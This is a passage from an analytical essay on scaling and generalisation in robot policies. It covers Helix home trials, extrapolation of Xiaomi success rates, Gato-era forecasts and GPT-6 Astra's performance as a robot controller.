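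### Do 183 failures show that Helix doesn't generalise?

Two other roboticists criticised the announcement within days, relying on Figure's own result rather than a new experiment. 极客公园 reports that Tony Zhao, co-founder of the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failed trials and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, defines generalisation as working in a new place every time, and concludes that a 44% failure rate proves imitation learning can't do it.

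Zhao's point about reliability is fair, because a robot that fails nearly half the time is not ready to work alone around children and pets. Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow, because a robot can fail in a new home for reasons other than the home being new.

One such reason is the length of the tasks. If every item in a task had the same independent chance of success, a 62% success rate with four towels would imply about 89% per towel, and a 40% rate with 14 toys would imply about 94% per toy. Chores this long would therefore often fail even in homes where Figure had collected data. 极客公园 makes a related point about Sunday Robotics, whose 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes can't be compared directly with Figure's four-towel result because each attempt involved only one garment.

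The success rate of the same models in homes from the training data is missing. If it was 60%, the models lost very little by moving to new homes, and the main problem is reliability everywhere. If it was 95%, Ensslen has a point. The closest substitute comes from another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). It reports that Helix 2.5, in 30 unseen homes and with half as much task data, matched the success rate of the earlier Helix 02 at a site where Figure had collected training data for it. This suggests that new homes are no longer a severe obstacle, but the two models differ in pretraining and starting weights, so the comparison doesn't measure how much either model's success rate drops in a new home.

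The increase from 35 successes to 237 is much stronger evidence. The two policies had the same task data and worked in the same homes, and the difference is far too large to be chance. 爱范儿 reports that none of the three tested chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data, so the improvement probably didn't come from huge numbers of human examples of those chores. Pretraining on human behaviour clearly helped the robots in unseen homes, but it may have helped just as much in familiar ones.

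### When a larger agent does worse on new tasks

A trade-off is most common when the training data is narrow. Suppose a robot has to pick up the red block, and in every demonstration the red block is on the left. "Reach for red" and "reach left" then fit the data equally well, and nothing in the data makes a larger network more likely than a small one to learn the right rule. Now suppose the red block is on the right in 1% of demonstrations. A network that always reaches left gets those wrong. A larger network is more likely to get them right, but it may do so either by learning about colour or by memorising the few exceptions. The more varied the exceptions are, the harder they are to memorise.

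This would explain why the game-playing agents of Yue and colleagues relied less on copying their past actions as they grew, except when trained on the smallest dataset. It also fits an earlier result that Hidaoui and colleagues cite. The best network of the same general type had a width of only 64 when trained on recordings of one task, but scores kept improving up to a width of 512 when training covered many warehouse tasks.

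Shortcuts based on a scene's appearance are harder to rule out, because a dataset can contain many tasks but few backgrounds. Such a shortcut may explain the clearest sign of a trade-off in a recent robot policy. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy did slightly better than the 2-billion-parameter one on familiar tasks but succeeded about half as often when the surroundings changed. Repeating the experiment with several training runs per policy, and with demonstrations recorded against many backgrounds, would show whether the larger network had come to depend on the scenery.

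Long fine-tuning could cause a trade-off too, since a network that keeps training on one task may lose what it learned from others, but the evidence is limited. Gato's stacking success dipped slightly when the number of fine-tuning episodes rose from 1,000 to 5,000, but it stayed close to the expert's level, and the test covered only the task Gato was being fine-tuned on. Other experiments used methods that would hide a decline. Schubert and colleagues chose the best number of fine-tuning steps for each dataset, and Hidaoui and colleagues evaluated the best checkpoint from each run. Both are sensible ways to measure what a network can do, but a developer who trains for too long won't get the same result. A direct test would fine-tune small and large networks well past their best point and measure performance on old, new and untrained tasks throughout.

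A trade-off is least likely when the training data already varies in the same ways as the new situations. Xiaomi's policies were trained on data from people working in many different places, and their success in unfamiliar rooms rose with model size across all three sizes. Hidaoui and colleagues trained warehouse networks on several layouts and team sizes, and the larger networks did better on layouts and team sizes that weren't in the training data.

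## How far can a trend in model size be extrapolated?

Three or four model sizes can show that larger agents did better over the range tested, but they can't determine the shape of the curve, so a forecast far beyond that range depends mostly on which formula the forecaster picks. Researchers have accurately predicted the loss of much larger models by training many smaller ones, but robot studies rarely include enough model sizes to try this.

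### Two curves through the same three points

Xiaomi's robot policies with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of trials in unfamiliar rooms, respectively. A forecaster might want to predict the success rate at 105 billion parameters, ten times the largest of these sizes.

One option is a power law for the failure rate, F = a × N^(−b), with N in billions of parameters. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line, ln F = ln a − b × ln N, which any spreadsheet can fit:

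| Parameters (billions) | ln N | Failure rate F | ln F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.956 | 0.39 | −0.942 |
| 5.1 | 1.629 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| 10.5 | 2.351 | 0.21 | −1.561 |

The least-squares line has a slope of −0.441 and an intercept of −0.571, so F = 0.565 × N^(−0.441), where F is the failure rate and N is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.441), or 0.36. At 105 billion parameters, the forecast failure rate is 0.073, which is a success rate of 93%.

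Another option adds a floor, F = F0 + a × N^(−b), for failures that no increase in size removes. This curve has three constants, so it can pass exactly through the three points. Subtracting one point from another removes F0, and dividing the differences removes a:

(2.6^(−b) − 5.1^(−b)) / (5.1^(−b) − 10.5^(−b)) = (0.39 − 0.25) / (0.25 − 0.21) = 3.5

Trial and error gives b = 1.91, and then a = 1.20 and F0 = 0.197. At 105 billion parameters, the part of the failure rate that shrinks with size is almost zero, and the forecast success rate is 80%.

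A compromise is to keep the floor but fix b at 1, which gives F = 0.140 + 0.637/N:

| Success rate | 2.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 10.5 billion | 105 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 61% | 75% | 79% | unknown |
| Power law, no floor | 62.9% | 72.4% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Floor, b = 1 | 61.5% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Floor, b = 1.91 | 61.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.3% |

All three curves stay within 3 points of the measurements, but at 105 billion parameters the failure rate on the lowest curve is 2.7 times that on the highest. The last curve fits the measurements exactly, but as with Gato's three sizes, this is not evidence that the curve is right. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) studies this problem in language-model scaling laws, where fits of nearly equal quality can also make very different predictions.

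### Adding the sampling error

The measured success rates are also uncertain. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* does not report trial counts. If each model had 12 to 30 trials on each of the four tasks, or 48 to 120 in total, the standard error of its overall success rate would be between about 4 and 7 percentage points.

Extrapolation magnifies these errors. For the power law without a floor, the forecast at 105 billion works out as

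ln F(105) = −1.80 × ln F(2.6) + 0.28 × ln F(5.1) + 2.51 × ln F(10.5)

If the largest model's measured failure rate were 10% too high, the forecast failure rate would be 27% too high. A similar error for the middle model would barely change the forecast. The 95% range for the forecast success rate is 81% to 97% with 120 trials per model, and 67% to 98% with 48. These ranges assume that the power law is correct and ignore differences between training runs.

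The estimated floor on the failure rate is just as sensitive to small changes in the results. If the largest policy had succeeded in five more of its 120 trials, its success rate would have been about 83%. The curve through the three points would then have a floor of 8% instead of 20%, and its forecast success rate would rise from 80% to 91%.

According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent generally widens the range of a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted range, and also having to estimate the floor widens it further.

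### Ceilings and averages

An agent's failure rate can level off because of the test rather than the network. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's trials are impossible, and each tenfold increase in model size halves the remaining failures, from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%. The total falls from 10% to 6%, 4% and 3%, so improvement appears to slow even though the network keeps improving at the same rate. An imitation agent's score can flatten near its expert's level for a similar reason. In both cases, a forecaster needs a harder test to find out what larger models can do.

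Average success can rise with parameter count even when success on some tasks doesn't. Yu and colleagues trained policies on DexJoCo, a set of five simulated tasks for two robot hands. When only the objects varied, their 552-billion-parameter policy had the highest average success, 42.1%, compared with 38.1% for the best smaller ones. But on the microwave task it scored 73.3%, while the other four policies scored between 81.3% and 89.3%. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain the gap, although another training run might not repeat it.

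Extrapolations can also go wrong when they are based on an average over different tasks. Suppose every task starts with a 40% failure rate. On half of them, the rate halves with each tenfold increase in model size, and on the rest it never changes. The average goes from 40% to 30%, 25% and 22.5%. A power law fitted to the first two values predicts 16.9% for the last one, which is too optimistic. A curve with a floor fits the average correctly, but a reader could conclude from it that increasing size has nearly stopped helping, when it still halves the failure rate on half of the tasks. Fitting each task separately would avoid both mistakes but require more trials.

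### Training settings and the meaning of size

Small models are more sensitive than larger ones to settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers found no usable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 settings at each size. They found one with 64 settings, and an accurate one with 256.

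A researcher who tries only a few training settings at every size will tend to undertrain the small models, which exaggerates the benefit of size. Tuning on a small model and reusing its settings can understate the benefit if those settings suit the large model badly. Robot policies cost too much to train hundreds of times at each size, so most published trends probably contain some error of this kind. Yu and colleagues used one learning rate for all their LIBERO policies. This is less risky than usual because the part they trained was almost identical each time, but the best rate could still depend on the backbone's features.

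Extrapolation also requires models that differ only in size. Even Xiaomi's three policies, which share a design, don't scale all their components in proportion. From the smallest to the middle policy, the backbone doubles in size and gains eight layers, while the action network grows by less than a third. From the middle to the largest, the backbone doubles again with no extra layers, and the action network grows 2.5-fold. If the size of the action network matters most, total parameter count is the wrong variable to extrapolate from.

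Models from different families also differ in pretraining, and a sparse model's size can be measured by total or active parameters. On LIBERO-PRO, the success rate was 21.8 percentage points higher with the sparse 552-billion-parameter backbone than with Cosmos 2B. That is a gain of 9 points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. If, hypothetically, 20 billion parameters were active for each token, the gain would be 22 points for each tenfold increase in active parameters. A straight-line forecast for a model ten times larger would then be 54% using total parameters and 67% using active parameters. Neither count is fully right, so it is safest to extrapolate among models with the same ratio of active to total parameters.

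### What 327 robotics papers show together

Pooling many studies could make up for the small number of model sizes in each. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and found 424 comparisons in which researchers varied data, model size or compute. They fitted a power law with a floor to the failure rate in each of the 214 comparisons that had at least three points.

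| What varied | Fits included | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve failures, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | −0.276 (−0.317 to −0.236) | −0.217 | 24-fold |
| Model size | 34 | −0.246 (−0.337 to −0.155) | −0.172 | 56-fold |
| Compute | 24 | −0.141 (−0.189 to −0.093) | −0.105 | 736-fold |

The last column assumes no floor, so it is a best case. All 24 compute fits come from a single paper.

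Ten times the parameters would remove 43% of failures at the mean exponent for model size and 33% at the median. At these rates, Xiaomi's largest policy would reach 88% or 86% success, respectively, if scaled to 105 billion parameters. Both figures fall between the two forecasts above. They are reasonable first guesses for someone who knows nothing else about the policy, but they don't measure how Xiaomi's policies scale.

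The pooled exponents for model size also deserve caution. Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between −1 and 0, which covered 87% of the comparisons. This filter drops cases where performance got worse with scale, so the average can't show how often that happens. It also drops very steep improvements, and would exclude the exponent of −1.91 from the floor curve above. When they kept only fits that explained the data well, the mean exponent for model size moved from −0.246 to −0.331. Many fits have as few as three points, and the median study of model size covered only a tenfold range.

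The exponents don't really support Sartor and Thompson's conclusion that performance improves notably faster with scale in robotics than in language, because a robot's failure rate and a language model's prediction loss are different quantities. The comparison also depends on whether the fit includes a floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for language models comes from a fit without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes one and has an exponent of about 0.34 for parameters, and compared with that, robotics improves no faster.

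In the review, the mean exponent for data was −0.389 on familiar tasks and −0.155 on unfamiliar ones, so a trend measured on familiar tasks could be far too steep for new ones. Each group includes only two studies of model size, too few to show whether the same is true of parameters. Borrowing an exponent from another project is risky either way, because Pearce and colleagues found that exponents changed with how images entered the network.

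### How well have fits predicted larger models?

The direct way to test a scaling law is to leave out the largest models, fit the curve to the rest and compare its forecast with the largest models' actual loss. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, did this with 485 language models and more than 1,000 fits. Their best forecasts were typically off by about 4% of the loss. Retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%, so there is little room to improve on 4% with single runs.

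Choshen and colleagues also tried borrowing the size exponent from another model family, which worked well for the OLMo models but badly for the OPT models. For OLMo, they predicted the loss at 7 billion parameters from runs at 1 billion with an error below 1%. For OPT, the error at 175 billion parameters was 15% when the largest model in the fit had 30 billion, 25% when it had 13 billion and 37% when it had 8.7 billion.

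Better experiments allow longer forecasts. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle physics models at 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, with several learning rates and random seeds tested for each. The researchers then trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The forecasts missed the measured loss by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. This is strong evidence that long extrapolation can work when all the models share one design and one dataset and are carefully tuned.

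The choice of formula affects an extrapolation's accuracy even when there is plenty of data. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on 112 compute-intensive runs that were not used in the fit. Its own formula, in which the effects of model size and data interact, had an average error of 0.60%. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which adds the two effects, had an error nearly four times as large. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that the choice of formula and fitting method can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the fit.

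*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) leaves out one backbone size at a time for vision-language models and predicts the error at that size from the others. It analyzes the middle sizes separately from the smallest and largest, because predicting a missing middle size is interpolation, which is easier than extrapolation. For forecasting how larger models will perform, the most useful tests are those that leave out the largest model.

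How far a fit can be extrapolated also depends on the number of runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 small runs. The laws agreed near the data and predicted well to about one order of magnitude beyond it, but diverged further out because their estimates of the floor differed widely. A fit to Xiaomi's three policies would have far fewer data points.

Most of these tests predict loss, and success on a task is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance jumped, fell, reversed direction or showed no clear trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more encouraging. Its fits predicted benchmark accuracy to within 3 percentage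 points on average, for models with up to 6.7 times the training compute of those used for fitting. But the fits left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method needs tasks on which small models already have some success.

Robot tasks often don't meet that condition. Among 125 comparisons of model size, Sartor and Thompson found 10 in which the smallest model never succeeded and a larger one did. When all the small models score zero, their results show no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a possible solution for language models. Its method gives small models hints, fits one S-shaped curve to accuracy across model scales and amounts of help, and uses that curve to predict how larger models will do without hints. A robotics version might start some trials with the charger already in the gripper, or the plug already aligned with the socket.

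### An experiment that would justify a forecast

A convincing experiment needs more sizes over a wider range. For example, it could test five policies, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, and forecast the failure rate at 100 billion. In a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, a 10% error in the largest policy's measured failure rate would change the forecast by 10%, compared with 27% for Xiaomi's three sizes. Five points are also two more than the minimum for fitting a curve with three constants, so the fit could be checked. The backbones should share one design and one pretraining dataset, and the action network should have the same share of the parameters at every size.

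Each model size needs its own tuning and at least three training runs with different random seeds. Most of the runs can use small models, which take less compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate that training one language model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million, if the amount of data grows in proportion to model size. Training every size on several amounts of data would let researchers compare the policies at equal data and at equal compute, and see whether a plateau comes from the network or from too few demonstrations.

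The policies also need far more trials than robot papers usually report, and in practice most of those trials have to be run in a simulator. With 1,000 trials at each of Xiaomi's three sizes and the same success rates, the 95% range for the power-law forecast would be 90–95%, well above the floor curve's forecast of 80%. With 120 trials, the range is 81–97%, which barely excludes 80%.

Before training the largest policy, the researchers should publish the formulas, the fitted constants and a range for each forecast. They can test the method first by predicting the 10-billion-parameter policy's score from the four smaller ones. The published forecasts should include at least one curve with a floor on the failure rate and one without, and the scores that would count against each. If the ranges are narrow enough, a success rate of 93% would count heavily against a 20% floor, and 80% would count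 heavily against the plain power law. A rate of 86% would fit neither, and would suggest a lower floor or a gentler slope than those fitted to the smaller policies.

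## What have forecasters drawn from these results?

In 2022 many people read Gato as evidence that a larger network of the same kind would become a general-purpose agent. Such agents did arrive, but they were developed from language models, and nobody has published a Gato 100 times as large. By autumn 2026 OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra outranked specialised robot policies on several broad tests without being fine-tuned for them, although it was very slow and bad at precise movement.

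### The case for a bigger Gato

Forecasters argued that a much larger version of DeepMind's network should be a general agent. A single network had learned hundreds of tasks and scored higher with each increase in size. DeepMind had stopped at 1.18 billion parameters to keep robot control fast enough, not because larger versions had failed. Reed and colleagues drew the same conclusion, writing that by scaling up the same basic approach "we can build a useful general-purpose agent".

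Nando de Freitas, a co-author of the Gato paper, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same post he also called for smarter memory, more kinds of input and new data, so he probably meant that no basic idea was missing, not that more parameters alone would be enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said on a podcast that the company was already scaling Gato up.

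Outside DeepMind, the argument appealed most to people who already expected scale to work. In an influential 2020 essay, quoted in Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), the writer Gwern described "the blessings of scale as the secret of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth). Gwern took Gato as further confirmation, because an ordinary transformer had learned a mix of unrelated tasks with no special tricks. Scaling Gato also looked affordable. Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 on Google's cloud, compared with more than $11 million for Google's language model PaLM.

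The last step of this argument is weak because Gato's score measures how closely it matches its experts on tasks it trained on. Gato could score 100% on every task without learning to do anything new. There was little evidence on new tasks, and only the block-stacking experiment compared the three model sizes on one.

The argument also depended on there being enough control data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a Gato 100 times as large would need about 2.4 trillion tokens and about three times Chinchilla's training compute. DeepMind could probably have paid for the compute, but Gato's control data came to 1.5 trillion tokens, more than half of it from randomised simulated bodies. One commentator gave a 95% probability that nobody would build a Gato that large, because the training data would be too hard to produce, and nobody has built one so far.

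### What moved on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question on when the first general AI will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass several tests, including a conversation with text, images and sound in which it passes for human. Another test is to assemble a detailed model car with suitable robot hardware, so the question is partly about control. Shortly after Gato's release, the combined forecast from 423 predictions was 2035, about a decade earlier than before the release.

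It's hard to say how much of that decade was due to Gato. The combined date doesn't include the forecasters' reasons, and some may still have been reacting to PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2, which had both appeared in the preceding six weeks.

Forecasters who explained their reasoning publicly drew different conclusions. One said that learning from many kinds of data no longer seemed to need a fundamental advance, and that this removed one of the last barriers to AGI. Another did not change their view, because a network of Gato's size could set aside 100 million parameters for each domain, enough for good results in most of them. This person expected separate networks that use one another as tools to be more useful than one network that does everything. A third came to see a single general system as slightly less likely, because learning one task seemed to help so little with others.

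Much of this disagreement came from differences in what people had expected. Someone who had expected hundreds of tasks to interfere badly with each other had good reason to update their forecast. But Gato provided little evidence about whether larger agents would handle unfamiliar tasks, which matters more for forecasting general AI, so a ten-year shift based on Gato alone would have been too large.

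### Scoring a sceptic

Oliver Sourbut's essay *Gato's Generalisation* is useful because its doubts are specific enough to check. Sourbut deliberately wrote it as a devil's advocate and warned that a more considered view might differ. Sourbut expects major advances in general agents in the 2020s and 2030s, but argues that Gato wasn't a step towards them.

Sourbut suggested that Gato might be better described as distillation, training one network to copy others that have already learned. The expert agents did the hard part, learning the tasks, in many cases from more than 100 million steps of experience each. On this reading, a larger Gato would copy its experts more faithfully but would be no more general than they were as a group.

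| What Sourbut expected | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related pretraining speeds up fine-tuning, while unrelated pretraining does little or hurts | Schubert and colleagues pretrained on 80 environments unlike the cart and pole, and still needed 100 to 1,000 times less data to learn it. Adding similar carts helped further. | Right about related data, too pessimistic about the rest |
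| Showing the agent a completed task works only if the goal closely resembles those in training | Schubert and colleagues' cloned policies failed on new bodies even with a recording of optimal behaviour in the prompt | Right for agents like Gato |
| Gato compares badly with its experts in parameters and in computation per step | RoboCat needed 1.18 billion parameters to beat specialists with 197 million and 438 million on towers | Probably right, but not measured for Gato |
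| Gato identifies the domain early, then handles each one more or less separately | RoboCat did better on a subset of tasks when it also trained on others, so similar tasks can share learning | Open for Gato, doubtful for similar tasks |
| Text and image pretraining helps control mainly by improving image features | In ScaleVLA, much of the gain from larger backbones came on tasks that require telling instructions apart | Open for Gato, too narrow for later agents |
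| Gato has no general planning core | Scores alone can't settle this | Open |

Sourbut was largely right about how Gato worked but less accurate about how much pretraining could transfer. Sourbut also wrote that meaningful success on tasks truly out of distribution would prompt a substantial change of mind. DeepMind's AdA came close to this a year later, and later general-purpose models achieved it more convincingly, but none of this success came from enlarging Gato.

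### A language model at the controls

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested Astra in six areas of robot control, with its weights fixed and nearly all the tests in simulators. Galbot is a Chinese robotics company whose researchers also worked on ScaleVLA.

In what the team calls direct control, Astra receives camera images, the positions of the robot's arms, the instruction and a record of its previous actions. It writes where each gripper should go next, and conventional software works out the joint angles. On the two-armed tasks, the robot carries out one to five steps before Astra receives new images.

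In hybrid control, the vision-language-action model π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps, and Astra either uses the first few or replaces them with a short correction of its own. For humanoid robots, Astra works with a pretrained controller that keeps the body balanced and moving.

| Test | Trials per method | Astra alone | Astra with a learned policy | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: one arm, mostly picking and placing | 50 | 98% | 92% | 36% (π0.5) |
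| RoboDojo: two arms, longer and more delicate tasks | 50 | 26% | 48% | 16% (π0.5, published results) |
| RoboCasa: all kitchen tasks | 75 | 33% | 39% | 23% (π0.5) |
| RoboCasa: only task combinations that π0.5 never trained on | 25 | 56% | 36% | 4% (π0.5) |
| Following route instructions through a building | 50 | 92% | not tested | 72% (best of five) |
| Finding a named kind of object | 50 | 82% | not tested | 66% (best of four) |

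The kitchen result on unseen combinations is the most relevant to Gato. Astra on its own succeeded in 14 of 25 episodes and π0.5 in 1 of 25, a difference far too large to be chance. π0.5 had not trained on these combinations, but Astra may have trained on similar tasks. π0.5 did better on single-step tasks that it had trained on, with 13 successes to Astra's 7.

Astra did much worse on tasks that depended on finger movement. In one test, a simulated hand already held a cylinder and had to keep turning it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for that task stayed within the allowed error 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but barely rotated it. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go while others support it, but Astra tended to keep its existing grip.

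Its success also depended heavily on the kind of output it had to produce. When it gave a humanoid's pretrained controllers simple commands, such as a walking speed or a target for the wrists, it beat the best of three published methods on 13 of 30 tasks. On an obstacle course, it instead had to specify the whole body's motion with 1,625 consistent numbers for every half second. It failed all five attempts, while a specialised planner reached the goal in 13 seconds.

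### How slow is it?

On the last attempt at the obstacle course, Astra needed 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each, to produce 30 seconds of movement. The simulator was paused during these calls, for about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total, but a real robot can't pause in mid-stride. Each call took about 800 times as long as the 50 milliseconds Gato had to choose an action.

Tabletop robot arms can wait while a model computes, but the episodes still take a long time and use many tokens. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes per episode on LIBERO-Plus and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, roughly nine times and more than ten times as long, respectively, as a family of specialised policies. The Galbot Team counted 1.13 billion tokens for 50 direct attempts at RoboDojo tasks, or about 23 million per attempt. Most of these tokens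 were earlier context that the system had stored and reused.

Hybrid control reduces how much movement Astra has to generate, but not always how much reasoning it has to do. On RoboDojo, 86% of the steps followed π0.5's proposals, and token use fell by 45%. In the kitchen tasks, however, the hybrid made more requests to Astra than direct control did, because Astra still had to review each proposal.

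### Broader tests of the same model

A comparison on ten RoboDojo tasks could exaggerate Astra's advantage, because the ten were chosen to include many on which π0.5 did badly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on all 42 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra averaged 22.5%, while the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3%. The lead is small and may come partly from the prompt, which gave Astra a written description of each task and its scoring stages that the other policies did not have.

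Astra and the leading robot policy had very different strengths, which the averages obscure. On open-ended tasks, Astra succeeded 31% of the time and the robot policy 2%. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the robot policy 17%. Astra built a block tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

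Astra does far better on tasks where the difficulty is remembering rather than moving. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92%), compared with 61% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) attributes much of Astra's strength to recovering from failed attempts, which lets it succeed more often when given more steps.

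### What this does to the inference from Gato

Astra confirms that one set of weights can control many kinds of robot, and it handles tasks much further from its training than Gato did. But its training data was a different mix from Gato's, which was mostly control recordings. Yu and colleagues write that Astra's abilities seem to draw on broad pretraining in vision, spatial understanding, reasoning and code, and that robot demonstrations were not their main source.

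In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder instead attributes Astra's ability to operate robots to its pretraining on first-person video of people and recordings of robots under human control. Vedder says Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to pretrain on both. Both accounts could be true if such recordings were a small but important part of the data. If Vedder is right, "language model" is a slightly misleading name for Astra, which retains some of Gato's approach. Training the same model without the physical recordings would show how much they matter.

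Astra's success also doesn't show that parameter count made the difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the same interface, and it succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts, compared with 22.5% for Astra. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data or training method, so it can't be placed on a scaling curve like Gato's.

Gato's curve would also have been a poor guide to what later agents could do. Gato copied fast, well-practised movements but conversed poorly, while Astra understands instructions and changes of plan but struggles with fast or delicate movement. A forecaster who extended Gato's average score would have predicted better performance on the same tasks and missed that the next big gains would come outside them.

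The forecaster who expected separate networks to use one another as tools was largely right. Astra with π0.5 beat either one alone on RoboDojo, and on tasks for dexterous hands, Astra raised the average completion score from 44 to 62 while supplying only 12% of the steps. But on RoboLab and the unseen kitchen tasks, Astra did better alone, probably because π0.5's suggestions were poor there and Astra wasted effort correcting them.

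The strict form of the 2022 forecast is still untested. The nearest thing to a larger Gato may be Generalist AI's GEN-0, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained mainly on physical manipulation, and improved with size. Its successor reached 99% success on three tasks after fine-tuning. Training mainly on control therefore still looks like a good way to make agents reliable on chosen tasks, but the broadest agents have come from general pretraining.

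### Is data the bottleneck for robots?

Potter first observes that language models improved steadily with more data, and that their datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. By one estimate, there are 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. There is no comparable public stock of robot data and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings of people operating robots remotely are useful for training.

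The stock of robot data is growing quickly, however. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise the shared Open X dataset, says in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest research datasets around 2023 held a few tens of hours, and that Open X brought together about 2,000. Physical Intelligence then collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* By November 2025 Generalist AI had 270,000 hours. That is 135 times as much as Open X after roughly two years, or a doubling every three to four months. These figures cover different kinds of recording by different groups, so the growth rate is only approximate.

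Nvidia has since gone further by recording people instead of robots. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a million-hour collection of first-person video with tracked heads and hands, a tenth of which Nvidia has released. If each second counted as 100 action tokens, as on Gato's stacking arm, a million hours would come to 360 billion tokens, slightly more than the 300 billion used to train GPT-3 but only about a thousandth of the estimated stock of text. This count overstates how much the recordings could teach a robot, because successive movements are repetitive and the recordings lack the forces and motor limits of any robot.

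Prediction error fell as the data grew in Xiaomi's and Generalist AI's experiments, which supports Potter's concern. The concern would be weaker if a model like Astra became reliable at precise work with little robot data, or if robot success rates levelled off while developers kept adding varied recordings. The second result would point to a problem that more data doesn't fix.

### Imitation first, then practice in simulation

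Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Imitation alone leaves robots prone to errors, and having people correct them on every new task would take too much labour. Vedder therefore proposes turning real scenes into conventional physics simulations, training the robot there, and applying what it learns in the real world.

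The closest measured support comes from tasks where reinforcement learning in simulation already works. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes how Figure used millions of attempts to train a virtual copy of its humanoid to walk, then installed the result on a physical robot, which could also walk. In the Galbot Team's tests, the policies that turned objects much better than Astra had also learned by reinforcement learning, but those tests were only in simulation.

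Walking is a favourable case because a floor, unlike a kitchen, is easy to simulate. The Galbot Team had Astra build simulated scenes from first-person videos, and found that placing a bottle a few centimetres from its true position was enough to make the robot miss it. In one well-measured kitchen, Astra's corrections and the known dimensions of the furniture reduced the average geometric error from 36 to 12 millimetres. But only one of three attempts to reproduce a person moving an apple led to a complete interaction. In the other two, the apple was lost during the lift.

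The main question is whether simulations can model contact accurately enough, and be built cheaply enough for thousands of different jobs. Vedder's view would look wrong if policies that succeeded in these simulations kept failing at contact on real robots, or if developers reached the same reliability by adding demonstrations alone. GEN-1's 99% success isn't clear evidence that demonstrations alone are enough, because its developers added reinforcement learning as well as data.

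### Is there spare compute?

Robotics developers may leave compute unused if they have too little data. In *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture*, Sugi cites an analysis of robot training compute by the research organisation Epoch AI under the heading "The compute overhang". An overhang here means that developers could train with much more compute than they do, so progress could speed up suddenly if suitable data appeared.

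DeepMind built Gato and Chinchilla in the same year, but Chinchilla used about 160 times as much training compute, as estimated by the 6ND rule. The overhang argument is based on this gap between robot models and the largest language models. The gap would be weaker evidence if larger robot models brought big gains on data that developers already have. Xiaomi's results suggest that they might, since its larger models succeeded more often after training on the same recordings.

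Astra complicates the argument further. If the best general robot controller is a frontier model, robotics already benefits from frontier-scale training, and some of the overhang is gone. The scarce compute may then be the compute needed to run the robot, and Astra's 40 seconds per decision is a serious obstacle.

### A forecast with a date

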